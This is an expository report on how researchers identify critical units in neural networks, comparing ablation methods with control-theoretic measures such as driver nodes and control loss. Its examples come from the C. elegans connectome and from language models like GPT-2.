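# Controllability and ablation as criteria for finding the critical units of a neural network

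## What it means for a unit to be critical

A neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another along weighted connections. The units are neurons in a brain and program variables in an artificial network, where training sets the weights. Networks of both kinds rarely depend on all their units equally. In image classifiers, for example, losing one unit usually makes little difference to accuracy, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke report in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). A unit is critical if the network does depend on it, and researchers look for such units in two main ways.

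One way to find critical units is ablation, in which the researcher removes a unit, or replaces its activity with an uninformative value, and measures what changes. Another comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. It uses controllability, the extent to which chosen inputs can bring a system's state, or chosen parts of it, to any desired value. On this view, a unit is critical because of its role in steering the network. The two approaches sometimes identify the same units and sometimes different ones.

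In this literature, "unit" can mean a neuron, a whole brain region, a hidden neuron of an artificial network, an attention head (a component of a language model that carries information from one word to another) or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that an algorithm extracts from a model and treats as one variable). The definitions below apply to all of them.

### A network as a linear system

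Collect the activities of all *n* units into one list of numbers, *x*, the state of the network. The simplest useful description of how the state changes is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu
y = Cx

The matrix A describes the connections between units. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the effect of unit *j* on the rate of change of unit *i*, and is zero if no connection runs from *j* to *i*. B specifies which units the external inputs *u* reach and how strongly. The outputs *y* are whatever the researcher is interested in, and C selects them from the state. *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Yan, Vértes and colleagues, 2017) models a worm's response to touch, with B marking the touch receptors and C the muscles.

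Real units are not linear. They saturate, or stay silent below a threshold. Linearising is the standard way round this, and Kim and Bassett (2019), in *Linear Dynamics & Control of Brain Networks*, work through it with a network of two units:

dx₁/dt = 2x₂ − sin x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = x₁² − x₂

Linearization starts from an operating point, normally a fixed point, where the activities stay constant if nothing disturbs them. The derivatives of each rate of change with respect to each activity, evaluated at that point, form A, and the derivatives with respect to each input form B. In the linear equations, *x* stands for deviations from the operating point, and the approximation is good while these stay small. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the rows of A are (−1, 2) and (0, −1).

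The zero in the second row arises because unit 1 influences unit 2 through the square of x₁, whose slope at zero is zero. The connection therefore drops out of the linear model, and Kim and Bassett find that an input into unit 1 cannot control unit 2. But the same equations have another fixed point, near x₁ = 0.48 and x₂ = 0.23, where the missing entry is about 0.96, and a network linearised there is fully controllable from unit 1. Controllability in this sense is a property of a network at an operating point. Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018) explain in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* that a nonlinear system is controllable if its linearisation along a trajectory is controllable, but may also be controllable when the linearisation is not.

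### Interventions, outcomes and four quantities

Any criterion for a critical unit combines an intervention with an outcome. The intervention can be removing the unit or driving it, and the outcome can be performance on a task, the size of the change in the output, or the set of states that inputs can reach.

Whether a unit counts as critical can depend on which outcome is measured. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features in the language model GPT-2 that respond to particular names, in a task where the model must choose which of two people's names completes a sentence. Ablating one such feature reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities) on prompts where that feature's name was the answer. With fifteen of these features ablated at once, the model still chose correctly on 98%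 of prompts. These features therefore count as important by change in output but not by accuracy.

This report uses four quantities to describe a unit. The ablation effect is the change in output or task performance caused by ablating the unit. The steering effect is the change in output caused by injecting a fixed extra signal into the unit while the rest of the network stays intact. Drivability is how strongly the unit's activity responds to the network's inputs, which researchers measure by varying the inputs *u* and recording the unit's activity without intervening on it. Control loss is the drop in the number of independently controllable outputs when the unit is deleted from the wiring diagram.

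The word "independently" matters in that last definition. Suppose one unit feeds two others and only the first receives a signal. Yan and colleagues use this case to show that the two downstream units rise and fall in a fixed proportion, whatever the signal. Nobody can move one without the other, so the two count as one controllable output. Units can therefore lose independent control and still be active. Towlson and colleagues note that worm muscles in this state can still contract, but their activity has to show some correlation.

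A small invented network shows how far apart the four quantities can lie. It has two inputs and two outputs, and every unit settles at the sum of what it receives. Units *a* and *b* are twins: both receive the first input, and both feed both outputs at strength 1. Unit *c* receives the second input and feeds only the second output, at strength 0.1. Unit *d* feeds both outputs at strength 1 but receives nothing. Set both inputs to 1, add up the changes in the two outputs, and the scores are these:

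| Unit | Ablation effect | Steering effect | Drivability | Control loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (or its twin *b*) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| *d* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Unit *d* is idle, so removing it changes nothing, but intervening on it is as effective as intervening on *a*. Unit *c* barely affects the output, but it is the only unit whose deletion reduces control, because without it the two outputs always move together. Unit *a* contributes nearly half the output, but deleting it doesn't reduce control because *b* remains.

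"Controllability" can mean three things in such a network. It can mean how far a unit can drive the rest of the network. The steering effect is a simple measure of this, and a fuller one would cover every state the network can reach through signals into that unit. "Controllability" can also mean drivability, which is how easily the inputs can drive the unit, or it can mean control loss. Authors do not always say which they mean.

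Controllability and ablation overlap as criteria, because control loss is computed by ablation. The researcher deletes a unit from a wiring diagram and compares how much inputs could control before and after, rather than recording how the network behaves. Like ordinary ablation, this method can miss a unit's importance when a spare unit can take its place. Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, deleted each of the 38,781 possible pairs of neurons from the worm's diagram and found 57 pairs whose deletion reduced control even though deleting either neuron alone did not.

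Control theorists also use "critical" in a sense that is easy to confuse with control loss. A driver node is one that must receive its own external signal for the whole network to be controllable. A network usually has several smallest possible sets of driver nodes, and Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, call a node critical if it belongs to all of them. They call a node "deletion critical" if removing it increases the number of driver nodes needed, and a node can meet one definition without meeting the other.

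### Where "necessary" and "sufficient" mislead

Biologists usually describe the results of these experiments with two terms from logic, "necessary" and "sufficient". A unit is necessary for a behaviour if silencing it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, trace this usage to genetics, where for about 70 years the words have referred to the results of removing a gene's function or adding to it. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have adopted both terms. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), setting a feature to zero suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs, and adding the feature's direction to the model's activity suggests sufficiency in a context.

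In *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) objected that biologists misapply the phrase, which has a fixed meaning in formal logic. Anderson and Sternberg replied that biologists use it as shorthand for the results of two different experiments, not as a definition. Their reply seems right, but the shorthand can still easily lead to mistakes that bear directly on the comparison of ablation with controllability.

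A null result from ablation does not prove that a unit does nothing, though reading it that way is the most common mistake. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from a language model on the same two-names task. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Ablating all three changes the right name's lead by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads, nearly idle until then, make up for the loss. This redundancy, in which other units can do a removed unit's work, makes the main heads look unnecessary and also hides the backups. Animals, too, can compensate in the days or weeks after a lesion. Anderson and Sternberg cite studies in which rapid, reversible silencing disrupted a behaviour that a lesion of the same structure had left intact.

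A unit can also be necessary for a behavior without controlling its strength. In Anderson and Sternberg's analogy, a car needs petrol to run, but filling a half-full tank does not make it go faster, while pressing the accelerator does. Biologists call the petrol's role permissive and the accelerator's instructive. Removing either one stops the car, so ablation cannot distinguish the two roles. Distinguishing them requires increasing the unit's activity, which is a steering experiment.

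Sufficiency is also a problematic criterion because it always depends on the rest of the system. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay points out that activating a brainstem structure may produce a mouse's cries, but not without vocal cords and lungs, and perhaps not if the circuits in between are in another state. Some AI researchers set a much stricter standard than producing the behaviour by driving one unit of an intact network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

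Driving a unit can produce a behaviour by a route that the network never normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a 2024 example in which Makelov and colleagues patched a model's activity along a direction with two components. One component tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was ordinarily dormant. The patch carried the signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer. This controlled the model but gave no evidence of how the model normally computes the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that such an experiment identifies something that can be used to control the model, but does not show that the model needs it.

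So necessity and sufficiency can each occur without the other. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* mentions the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, where activation was sufficient for retrieving a memory although several studies had argued that the region was not necessary for it. And when an experiment manipulates a whole population of neurons, the ones whose silencing abolishes a behaviour may not be the ones whose activation evokes it. Anderson and Sternberg concede this and would say only that the neurons are necessary and also sufficient "as a population", which is not enough to rank single units.

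### How to compare two rankings

Suppose that one criterion ranks *n* units by ablation effect and another ranks them by some form of controllability. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement over the whole list. Take the difference *d* between each unit's two ranks; then, if there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The trouble is that every unit counts, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. Since the interest lies at the top, it makes sense to count as well how many units the two top-*k* lists have in common.

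That count needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the lists are unrelated, each of the *k* units on one list has a probability of *k*/*n* of appearing on the other, so the expected overlap is *k*²/*n*. Two top-20 lists from 300 units share 400/300, or 1.3 units, on average. An overlap of four or more occurs by chance in 3 to 4 per cent of cases, and five or more in fewer than 1 per cent. The expected overlap is much larger in small networks. Two top-20 lists from 60 units share nearly seven units on average.

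Control loss fits this scheme badly because it is a whole number and usually zero. In the worm calculation, Towlson and Barabási start from 20 neurons, out of 279, whose individual deletion reduces control, each by one muscle. The other 259 tie at zero, so control loss classifies neurons more than it ranks them. The sensible comparison is between these 20 neurons and the 20 with the largest ablation effects.

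Agreement above chance is still weak evidence if a cruder measure would have done as well. Random units are the minimum baseline. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units in several language models that responded most to grammatical agreement and set them to an average value. Performance fell by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%.

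Any comparison should also include the number of connections a unit has as a baseline, since it is easy to compute and both criteria may track it. Some control measures follow it very closely. *The evolution of network controllability in growing networks* (2021) finds that the fraction of nodes belonging to every smallest driver set equals the fraction with no incoming connections, so one could find those nodes by counting incoming connections. *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) adds that driver nodes tend not to be highly connected, so a ranking of units by how often they serve as drivers could run opposite to any ranking that favours hubs. For ablation, Barrett and colleagues report that the summed absolute size of the weights is among the best signals of importance in artificial networks.

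Two criteria can agree simply because both depend on connection count. If each correlates with connection count at 0.7 and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and a researcher who didn't check connection count would take that for a meaningful match. Comparing units with similar numbers of connections avoids this problem, but it requires deciding which connections to count. Towlson and colleagues argue that rankings by connectivity offer no objective way to choose between, say, all of a neuron's connections and only those to muscles, and no principled cut-off above which a neuron counts as essential. It is therefore safer to try several counts and credit a criterion only with the units that none of them would have found.

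## How units are ranked by ablation

To rank units by ablation, a researcher needs a task, a loss (a number that rises as the network's outputs get worse) and a value to replace each unit's activity. She first records the intact network's average loss on a set of test inputs. Then she ablates one unit, runs the same inputs again, records how much the loss has risen, and restores the unit before moving on to the next. The unit whose removal raises the loss most ranks first.

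Write M(x) for the intact network's output on input *x*, and M(x; A = a) for its output when unit A has the value *a* whatever the input. If L is the loss and E the average over the task's inputs X and correct answers Y, the ablation effect of A is

E[L(M(X; A = a), Y)] − E[L(M(X), Y)]

Some researchers replace Y with the intact network's own output, as Li and Janson do in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). This changes the sign of the effect for a unit that causes mistakes. Ablating such a unit brings the outputs closer to the correct answers, so its effect is negative when measured against Y. But ablation also moves the outputs away from those of the intact network, so the effect is positive when measured against them.

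One run per unit is cheap for the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model and hopeless for a model with a billion neurons. For large models, researchers often estimate the effects instead. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use attribution patching, which scores every neuron at once from pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". A neuron's score is

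(activity on the original prompt − activity on the altered prompt) × slope of the output with respect to that activity

This is a linear estimate of what would happen if the neuron took its value from the altered prompt. The slope describes only small changes, though, and Li and Janson object that such local measures can misjudge a component of a highly nonlinear model. A unit whose influence has saturated has a slope near zero even if removing it would badly damage the model.

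### The replacement value

Downstream units still take input from an ablated unit, so the experimenter has to choose a number to replace its output, and that choice affects the ranking. Li and Janson compared the usual choices on GPT-2 small, using the two-names task described earlier. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention) one at a time.

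| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss rise under optimal ablation, as a share of the rise under this method (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | E[A(X)] | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | A(X′), where X′ is another input drawn at random | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of *x* without the relevant information | 1 | 88.9% |
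| Optimal | the constant *c* that minimises E[L(M(X; A = c), M(X))] | 0.907 | 100% |

They distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. The first is deletion, in which the network loses the information the unit carried about the input. Only this loss reflects what the unit contributes. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the new value carries false information or combines with the rest of the network's activity in a way that never occurred in training.

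Zero ablation is prone to spoofing because zero may lie far outside a unit's usual range. The mean lies inside that range, but the unit may never take that value. For example, a unit that is always at either 0 or 10 has a mean of 5. Resampling inserts a value that the unit did take, but on a different input, so the network may respond partly as if it had received that input.

Counterfactual ablation avoids most of these clashes because the altered prompt shares nearly all its words with the original. In the two-names task, only the names differ. But someone has to design the altered prompts for each task, and some tasks have no good ones. The replacement also still depends on *x*, so it can retain information that the ablation was supposed to remove.

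Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. In zero, mean and resample ablation, the replacement value is independent of the input, so the expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants and cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Optimal ablation therefore never gives a larger effect than these three methods. Like the other methods' replacement values, the optimal constant carries no information about the input, so any extra effect under those methods must be spoofing. By this measure, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the median component's effect under zero ablation, 82% under resample ablation and 67% under mean ablation.

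No formula gives the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. The drawback is that this fitting in effect retunes the network slightly to compensate for the missing unit. The methods can also give completely different results for a unit whose activity never varies. If a unit's activity is 5 on every input, it conveys no information, and mean and optimal ablation both give it an effect of exactly zero, but zero ablation may show that the network collapses without it. Neither result is wrong, because such a unit is indispensable without being informative, like the petrol in Anderson and Sternberg's car. A researcher therefore has to decide whether "critical" means indispensable or informative.

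How much the choice matters in a larger model is clear from tests by Han and colleagues on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion parameters. They took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive attribution scores for one task, ablated them together and measured accuracy on other tasks from the same domain. These are the average falls in percentage points:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
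|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under all three methods, performance fell less on tasks from other domains, by at most 3.7 points on average, so Han and colleagues' conclusion about specialised groups of neurons holds up. But counterfactual ablation did between two and eight times as much damage as the other methods, because the altered prompt here has its own right answer and the swapped activity pushes the model towards it. The order of the domains also changes, with language first under zero ablation and formal reasoning first under the other two. The same neurons were ablated as a group each time, so these results do not show how differently the methods would rank single neurons.

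Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They give a model pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. Let *m* be the midpoint of a unit's activities on the two statements, and Δ its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the present one. Setting the unit to a value *v* then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

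At λ = 1 the unit has its normal activity, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement.

Suppose a unit's activity is 3 on the true statement of a pair and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past a full reversal. On the false statement the dose is +2, so "removing" the unit doubles the signal it normally sends. Mean ablation, which sets the activity to 2, gives a dose of 0 on both. But if the same unit's activities on another pair are 2.2 and 2.0, setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1 on the true statement, because the two activities are so close. So even under mean ablation the dose varies from one pair to the next, and the researcher does not control it.

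### Units that depend on one another

Ablating one neuron at a time misses redundant units, so Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ablated neurons cumulatively in a fixed order. They note that the combined damage is often greater than the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron alone.

Neurons can be ranked by measures that require no ablation, such as how much a neuron's activity reveals about the class of an image. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, removing the neurons ranked least informative did more harm than removing random ones. Within a single layer, however, more informative neurons tended to matter more. Neurons in deeper layers are generally more informative, so a ranking across the whole network confuses a neuron's importance with its depth. *Much Easier Said Than Done* also reports only a weak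 relationship, in four larger image classifiers, between the units a linear classifier relies on to read out the class and the units whose ablation causes errors. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better. This is partly to be expected if ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, because that changes units with high average activity more.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players, deals with redundancy directly. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of unit *i* is

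φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of units that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of units in it. This is the same as adding the units to an empty network in a random order and averaging what *i* adds when its turn comes.

In a network with three units, *p*, *q* and *r*, performance might gain 8 points if *p* or *q* is intact, with no bonus for having both, and 2 points if *r* is intact. Ablating *p* or *q* alone has no effect, while ablating *r* alone lowers performance by 2 points, so single ablation ranks *r* first. A unit's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over the six possible orders of adding the units. Unit *p* adds 8 points in the three orders where it comes before *q* and nothing in the other three, so its value is 4. By symmetry *q* also gets 4, while *r* gets 2. The values add up to the full 10 points,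 and *p* and *q* now rank above *r*.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to neural networks in 2020 under the name Neuron Shapley. Their method replaces a component's value with its mean over the training distribution, as Li and Janson note. With 144 attention heads there are more than 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test, so in practice one samples random orders. Each order takes about as many runs as there are units, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the example, *p* adds either 8 or 0, a standard deviation of 4, so it takes 100 orders to reduce the standard error to 0.4. For 144 heads, 100 orders would take 14,400 runs over the test set, compared with 144 for single ablation.

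The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of S, so on average half the other units are missing, and much of the score comes from networks too damaged to resemble the original. It is suited to dividing credit for a network's performance among its units, while single ablation is better for finding out what happens if one unit fails.

Cumulative masking takes less computation. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, applied it to 21 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed, a measure of drivability. Then they set neurons to zero from the top of the list downwards until perplexity, roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word, had risen at least tenfold. Eighteen of the models reached this point with 13 neurons or fewer, and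 the most needed for any model was 45. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, masking three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. After masking, that model and two others of similar size scored zero on all seven benchmarks tried.

Masking the neurons in ranked order barely changes perplexity at first, then raises it suddenly. Masking any one of them alone has little effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) concludes that the neurons form one interdependent unit, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The search tests only sets taken in order from the top of the list, so a set of 45 may contain a few neurons that matter and many that are included only because they rank above those few.

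Spoofing probably plays a part too. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. A model that guessed evenly among Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only 256,000. The damaged model is therefore confidently wrong, which loss of information alone does not explain. Still, the result is a reason for caution about ranking neurons one at a time. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their activity or gradient, masking as many as 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly in the three large models they tested.

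### Compensation within a single run

The backup heads described earlier make up for a loss while the model is still processing the same input, which researchers call self-repair. The model isn't learning, since its weights stay fixed. Later layers produce different output because they receive different input. Ahmad and colleagues trace reports of self-repair back to 2022, when Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small and saw a backup head take over while heads that oppose the right name weakened. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

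The latest measurements come from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who work on the same two-names task and draw up an exact account of the damage:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the amount the ablated heads had been adding directly to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and H is the fall in that lead at the output. The other terms, R, B and N, make up the repair. R comes from heads that normally suppress the right name and do so less when its signal is weaker. B is the net change in what all the remaining heads and MLP layers contribute, and N comes from the final rescaling of the model's activity. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, repair totaled 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B.

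They then compared six models of the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. For each, they calculated the effect of ablating enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repair more than offset the loss, leaving the right name's lead about 0.05 logits higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead fell by 0.38 logits. An ablation ranking would therefore place these heads high in the large model and treat them as worthless in the small one, although their direct contributions were the same.

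Part of the explanation is that the small model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally reduce the right name's lead by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model. The large model still has working backup heads. In a test with a deficit of 0.85 logits, the lead fell by 0.58 when the backup heads could respond and by 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held selected ones at their normal output. Holding other units fixed in this way lets a researcher measure a unit's effect with and without compensation. The trend with size is less certain than these measurements because the evidence comes from a single templated task and one trained model of each size, though a second family of models showed a similar trend when the researchers stored the heads' weights at low precision.

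Ahmad and colleagues argue that the word "repair" is misleading, because nothing switches on after the ablation. In their account, a downstream unit contributes

own + γλ

to the right answer, where λ is the dose applied to the upstream unit, γ is a fixed coupling and "own" is what the downstream unit contributes from other sources. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight that opposes the upstream signal all the time, and its contribution rises when that signal fades. This would also explain backup heads that look idle in an intact model, like those in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing at λ = 1, because the two terms cancel, and contributes 1 as soon as the upstream signal has gone.

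If a downstream component is a backup that switches on, its response should stay flat up to some dose and then rise, whereas a counterweight's response should follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 52 behaved as counterweights, 16 reinforced the upstream signal, and 13 showed no reliable coupling. Lines fitted at three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two others, depending on the model. The results at these five doses are evidence against a sharp switch, but they don't rule out a gentle curve. The proportions aren't very informative on their own, because the components were chosen for writing words connected with truth and falsity. If the counterweight account is right, self-repair is an interaction between units like any other, and a unit's ablation effect depends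 on how active the units upstream of it are.

### Ablation in animals

Neuroscientists ablated neurons long before anyone did it to a language model, and Qin and colleagues modelled their masking on lesion studies. In a small transparent animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, a researcher can kill a single neuron by focusing a laser on it through a microscope. Anaesthetising and mounting the worm may itself alter its behaviour, so the proper control is a mock-ablated worm, which is handled the same way but doesn't receive the killing pulse.

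Genetic methods act on a chosen type of cell. Researchers can make the cells produce a protein that kills them, or a toxin that leaves them alive but stops them releasing their chemical signals. Optical silencing uses light-sensitive proteins that inhibit a neuron while it is illuminated and let it recover afterwards. Because light warms tissue and many animals respond to light, the control animals receive the same light but lack a working version of the protein.

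All these methods are closer to zero ablation than to mean ablation. Many neurons fire steadily even at rest, and silencing one removes this background activity along with any information the neuron carries. Losing the background activity may be enough to make downstream cells fail. Killing a neuron also removes any direct electrical connections it provided between its neighbours.

How long a neuron has been silent or missing also affects the result. Brief optical silencing resembles ablation in a language model because connections have little time to change, so only fast compensation can occur. After a permanent loss, slower compensation can occur too, and if the neuron died early in life, the nervous system develops without it. Slow compensation may explain the cases mentioned earlier, in which rapid silencing disrupted a behaviour that a lesion had left intact. Alternatively, the sudden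 silencing may have disturbed other cells that the behaviour depends on, even though the silenced structure sent them no information the behaviour requires. Behavioural results alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Control loss is calculated as if every remaining connection stayed the same, so its predictions fit an animal tested soon after the loss better than one that has had time to adapt.

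## How units are ranked by structural controllability

Computing control loss requires only a wiring diagram and a yes-or-no definition of control. Structural controllability does not consider input size, so control counts as possible even if it would take an absurdly large input. Measures of control energy take that size into account.

### Kalman's rank condition

In 1963 Rudolf Kalman published a test for linear systems of the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu. Suppose that all *n* activities start at zero. At first an input can push the state only in the directions given by the columns of B. The connections then turn that push into the directions AB, then A²B, and so on, and every state the system can reach is a weighted sum of these columns. Powers of A from the *n*th upwards add no new direction. The system is therefore controllable if, and only if, the matrix

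[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank *n*. The rank is the number of independent columns, meaning columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others.

Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control principles of complex systems*, apply the test to the earlier example of one source feeding two units, which has the shape of a fork. Unit 1 receives a signal at strength *b* and feeds units 2 and 3 at strengths a₂₁ and a₃₁. The three columns are

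(b, 0, 0), (0, a₂₁b, a₃₁b), (0, 0, 0)

and the rank is 2. It falls one short because units 2 and 3 keep the fixed proportion a₃₁x₂ = a₂₁x₃ whatever the signal. A second signal into either of them supplies the missing direction.

### Finding driver nodes from the wiring

The weights this test requires are unknown for most nervous systems. Even with known weights, the calculation fails in large networks because the matrix entries are products of many weights and become so large or small that rounding errors swamp them.

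C.-T. Lin found a way round both problems in 1974. He treated every connection in the diagram as a free number other than zero, and every missing connection as a fixed zero. A wiring is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free numbers gives the matrix full rank. Almost every other choice then does so too, because the rank falls short only where certain polynomials in the weights equal exactly zero. Suppose units 2 and 3 of the fork also feed each other. One signal into unit 1 now controls all three units unless

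a₃₂a₂₁² = a₂₃a₃₁²

Randomly drawn weights almost never satisfy this equation, but weights that all equal 1 do. Kalman's test therefore gives the opposite answer when every connection is set to 1 than when the weights are random.

Lin also proved that a wiring can fail to be structurally controllable in only two ways. Either no path runs from the inputs to some unit, or the wiring contains a dilation, which is a set of units that receives connections from fewer sources than it has members. Units 2 and 3 of the original fork form a dilation because both receive connections only from unit 1.

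That settles whether a given set of inputs is enough, but not which units should receive them, and trying every possible set would take about 2ⁿ tests. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, solved this by means of matching. A matching is a set of connections in which no two start at the same unit and no two end at the same unit. The idea behind it is that a unit can pass an independent signal to only one other unit. A maximum matching, M*, contains as many connections as possible, and any unit at which none of them ends must receive its own external signal. The smallest number of driver nodes is therefore

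N_D = max(n − |M*|, 1)

where |M*| is the number of connections in the matching. These connections form separate paths and closed loops. One signal enters at the head of each path, and a loop can share a signal with a path, so N_D counts independent signals and not the places where they enter. Standard algorithms find a maximum matching quickly even in large networks.

In the fork, both connections start at unit 1, so the matching can include only one of them and the network needs 3 − 1 = 2 driver nodes. Hubs tend not to be driver nodes because a unit with many incoming connections has many chances to be at the end of a matched connection.

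Mengiste, Aertsen and Kumar (2015), in *Effect of edge pruning on structural controllability and observability of complex networks*, found 49 driver nodes among 297 worm neurons, 39 among 360 regions of the macaque brain and only 4 among 213 regions of the mouse brain. They then deleted the worm's connections one by one until any further deletion would have split the network. The number of driver nodes rose only to 58 on average when they left the matched connections until last, but to 243 when they deleted those connections first. Most of the worm's wiring therefore has little effect on the number of driver nodes, although it may still be very important to how the worm functions.

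### Control of chosen outputs

Few researchers need to control every unit. In target control, only the outputs selected by C have to reach arbitrary values, and the number that inputs can control independently is the rank of

[CB, CAB, CA²B, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B]

as *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) sets out. Take a chain in which unit 1 feeds unit 2 and unit 2 feeds unit 3. A signal enters unit 1 at strength 1, and the outputs are units 2 and 3. The columns are (0, 0), (a₂₁, 0) and (0, a₃₂a₂₁), so the rank is 2 and one signal controls both outputs. This works because the signal takes one step longer to reach unit 3, whereas in the fork it reaches both outputs at once.

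Gao and colleagues generalised the point in 2014. In a network without loops, one unit can control any number of targets if its distance to each is different, according to *Efficient target control of complex networks based on preferential matching* (2016). Finding the smallest set of driver nodes for an arbitrary set of targets is much harder, and no efficient method is known for the general case. The results of approximate methods can depend on arbitrary choices. In the same paper's four-target example, choosing one of two equally eligible connections at an intermediate step leads to a single driver node, and choosing the other leads to more.

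When the inputs are fixed, as with the worm's touch receptors, no search is needed. Yan and colleagues make a copy of the network for each time step, with every connection running from one copy to the next. The number of controllable outputs is the largest number of paths from inputs to outputs that never use the same unit at the same time step. In the fork, both paths need unit 1 at the same time step, so the count is one. In the chain, the path to unit 3 passes through unit 1 a step earlier than the path to unit 2, so the count is two.

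Finding the path count is the same problem as finding the greatest flow through a system of pipes, where each unit and each connection can carry a flow of one. Computers solve this problem easily. In general, the path count is an upper limit on the rank, because the same weights recur at every time step and the effects of different sets of paths may cancel. Yan and colleagues also derive a lower limit. Repeating the count with a unit removed gives that unit's control loss.

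The rank can also be computed directly if the network is small enough. *Step-wise target controllability identifies dysregulated pathways of macrophage networks in multiple sclerosis* (2020) recommends first discarding every unit that is not on any route from the driver node to a target. Those units cannot affect the result, and removing them keeps the calculation reliable in larger networks.

### Two rankings, and a chain that separates them

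The first ranking orders units by how often they appear in the smallest driver sets. Units that appear in all of these sets are critical, those in only some are intermittent, and those in none are redundant. The fork has two smallest driver sets, units 1 and 2 or units 1 and 3, so unit 1 is critical and the other two are intermittent.

A unit is a driver node because the other units cannot control it independently, so this ranking does not measure how much a unit influences others. For example, a unit with no connections belongs to every driver set. The ranking also separates units poorly in dense networks. Liu and Barabási describe a threshold, at about 5.4 connections per unit in purely random networks, above which either nearly all units are redundant or more than 90% can serve as driver nodes.

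For the second ranking, the researcher deletes a unit and recomputes the number of driver nodes the rest of the network needs. The unit is indispensable (Liu and Barabási's "deletion critical") if the number rises, neutral if it stays the same, and dispensable if it falls. In a directed network of human proteins, the indispensable proteins tend to be linked to disease or to be targets of viruses and approved drugs.

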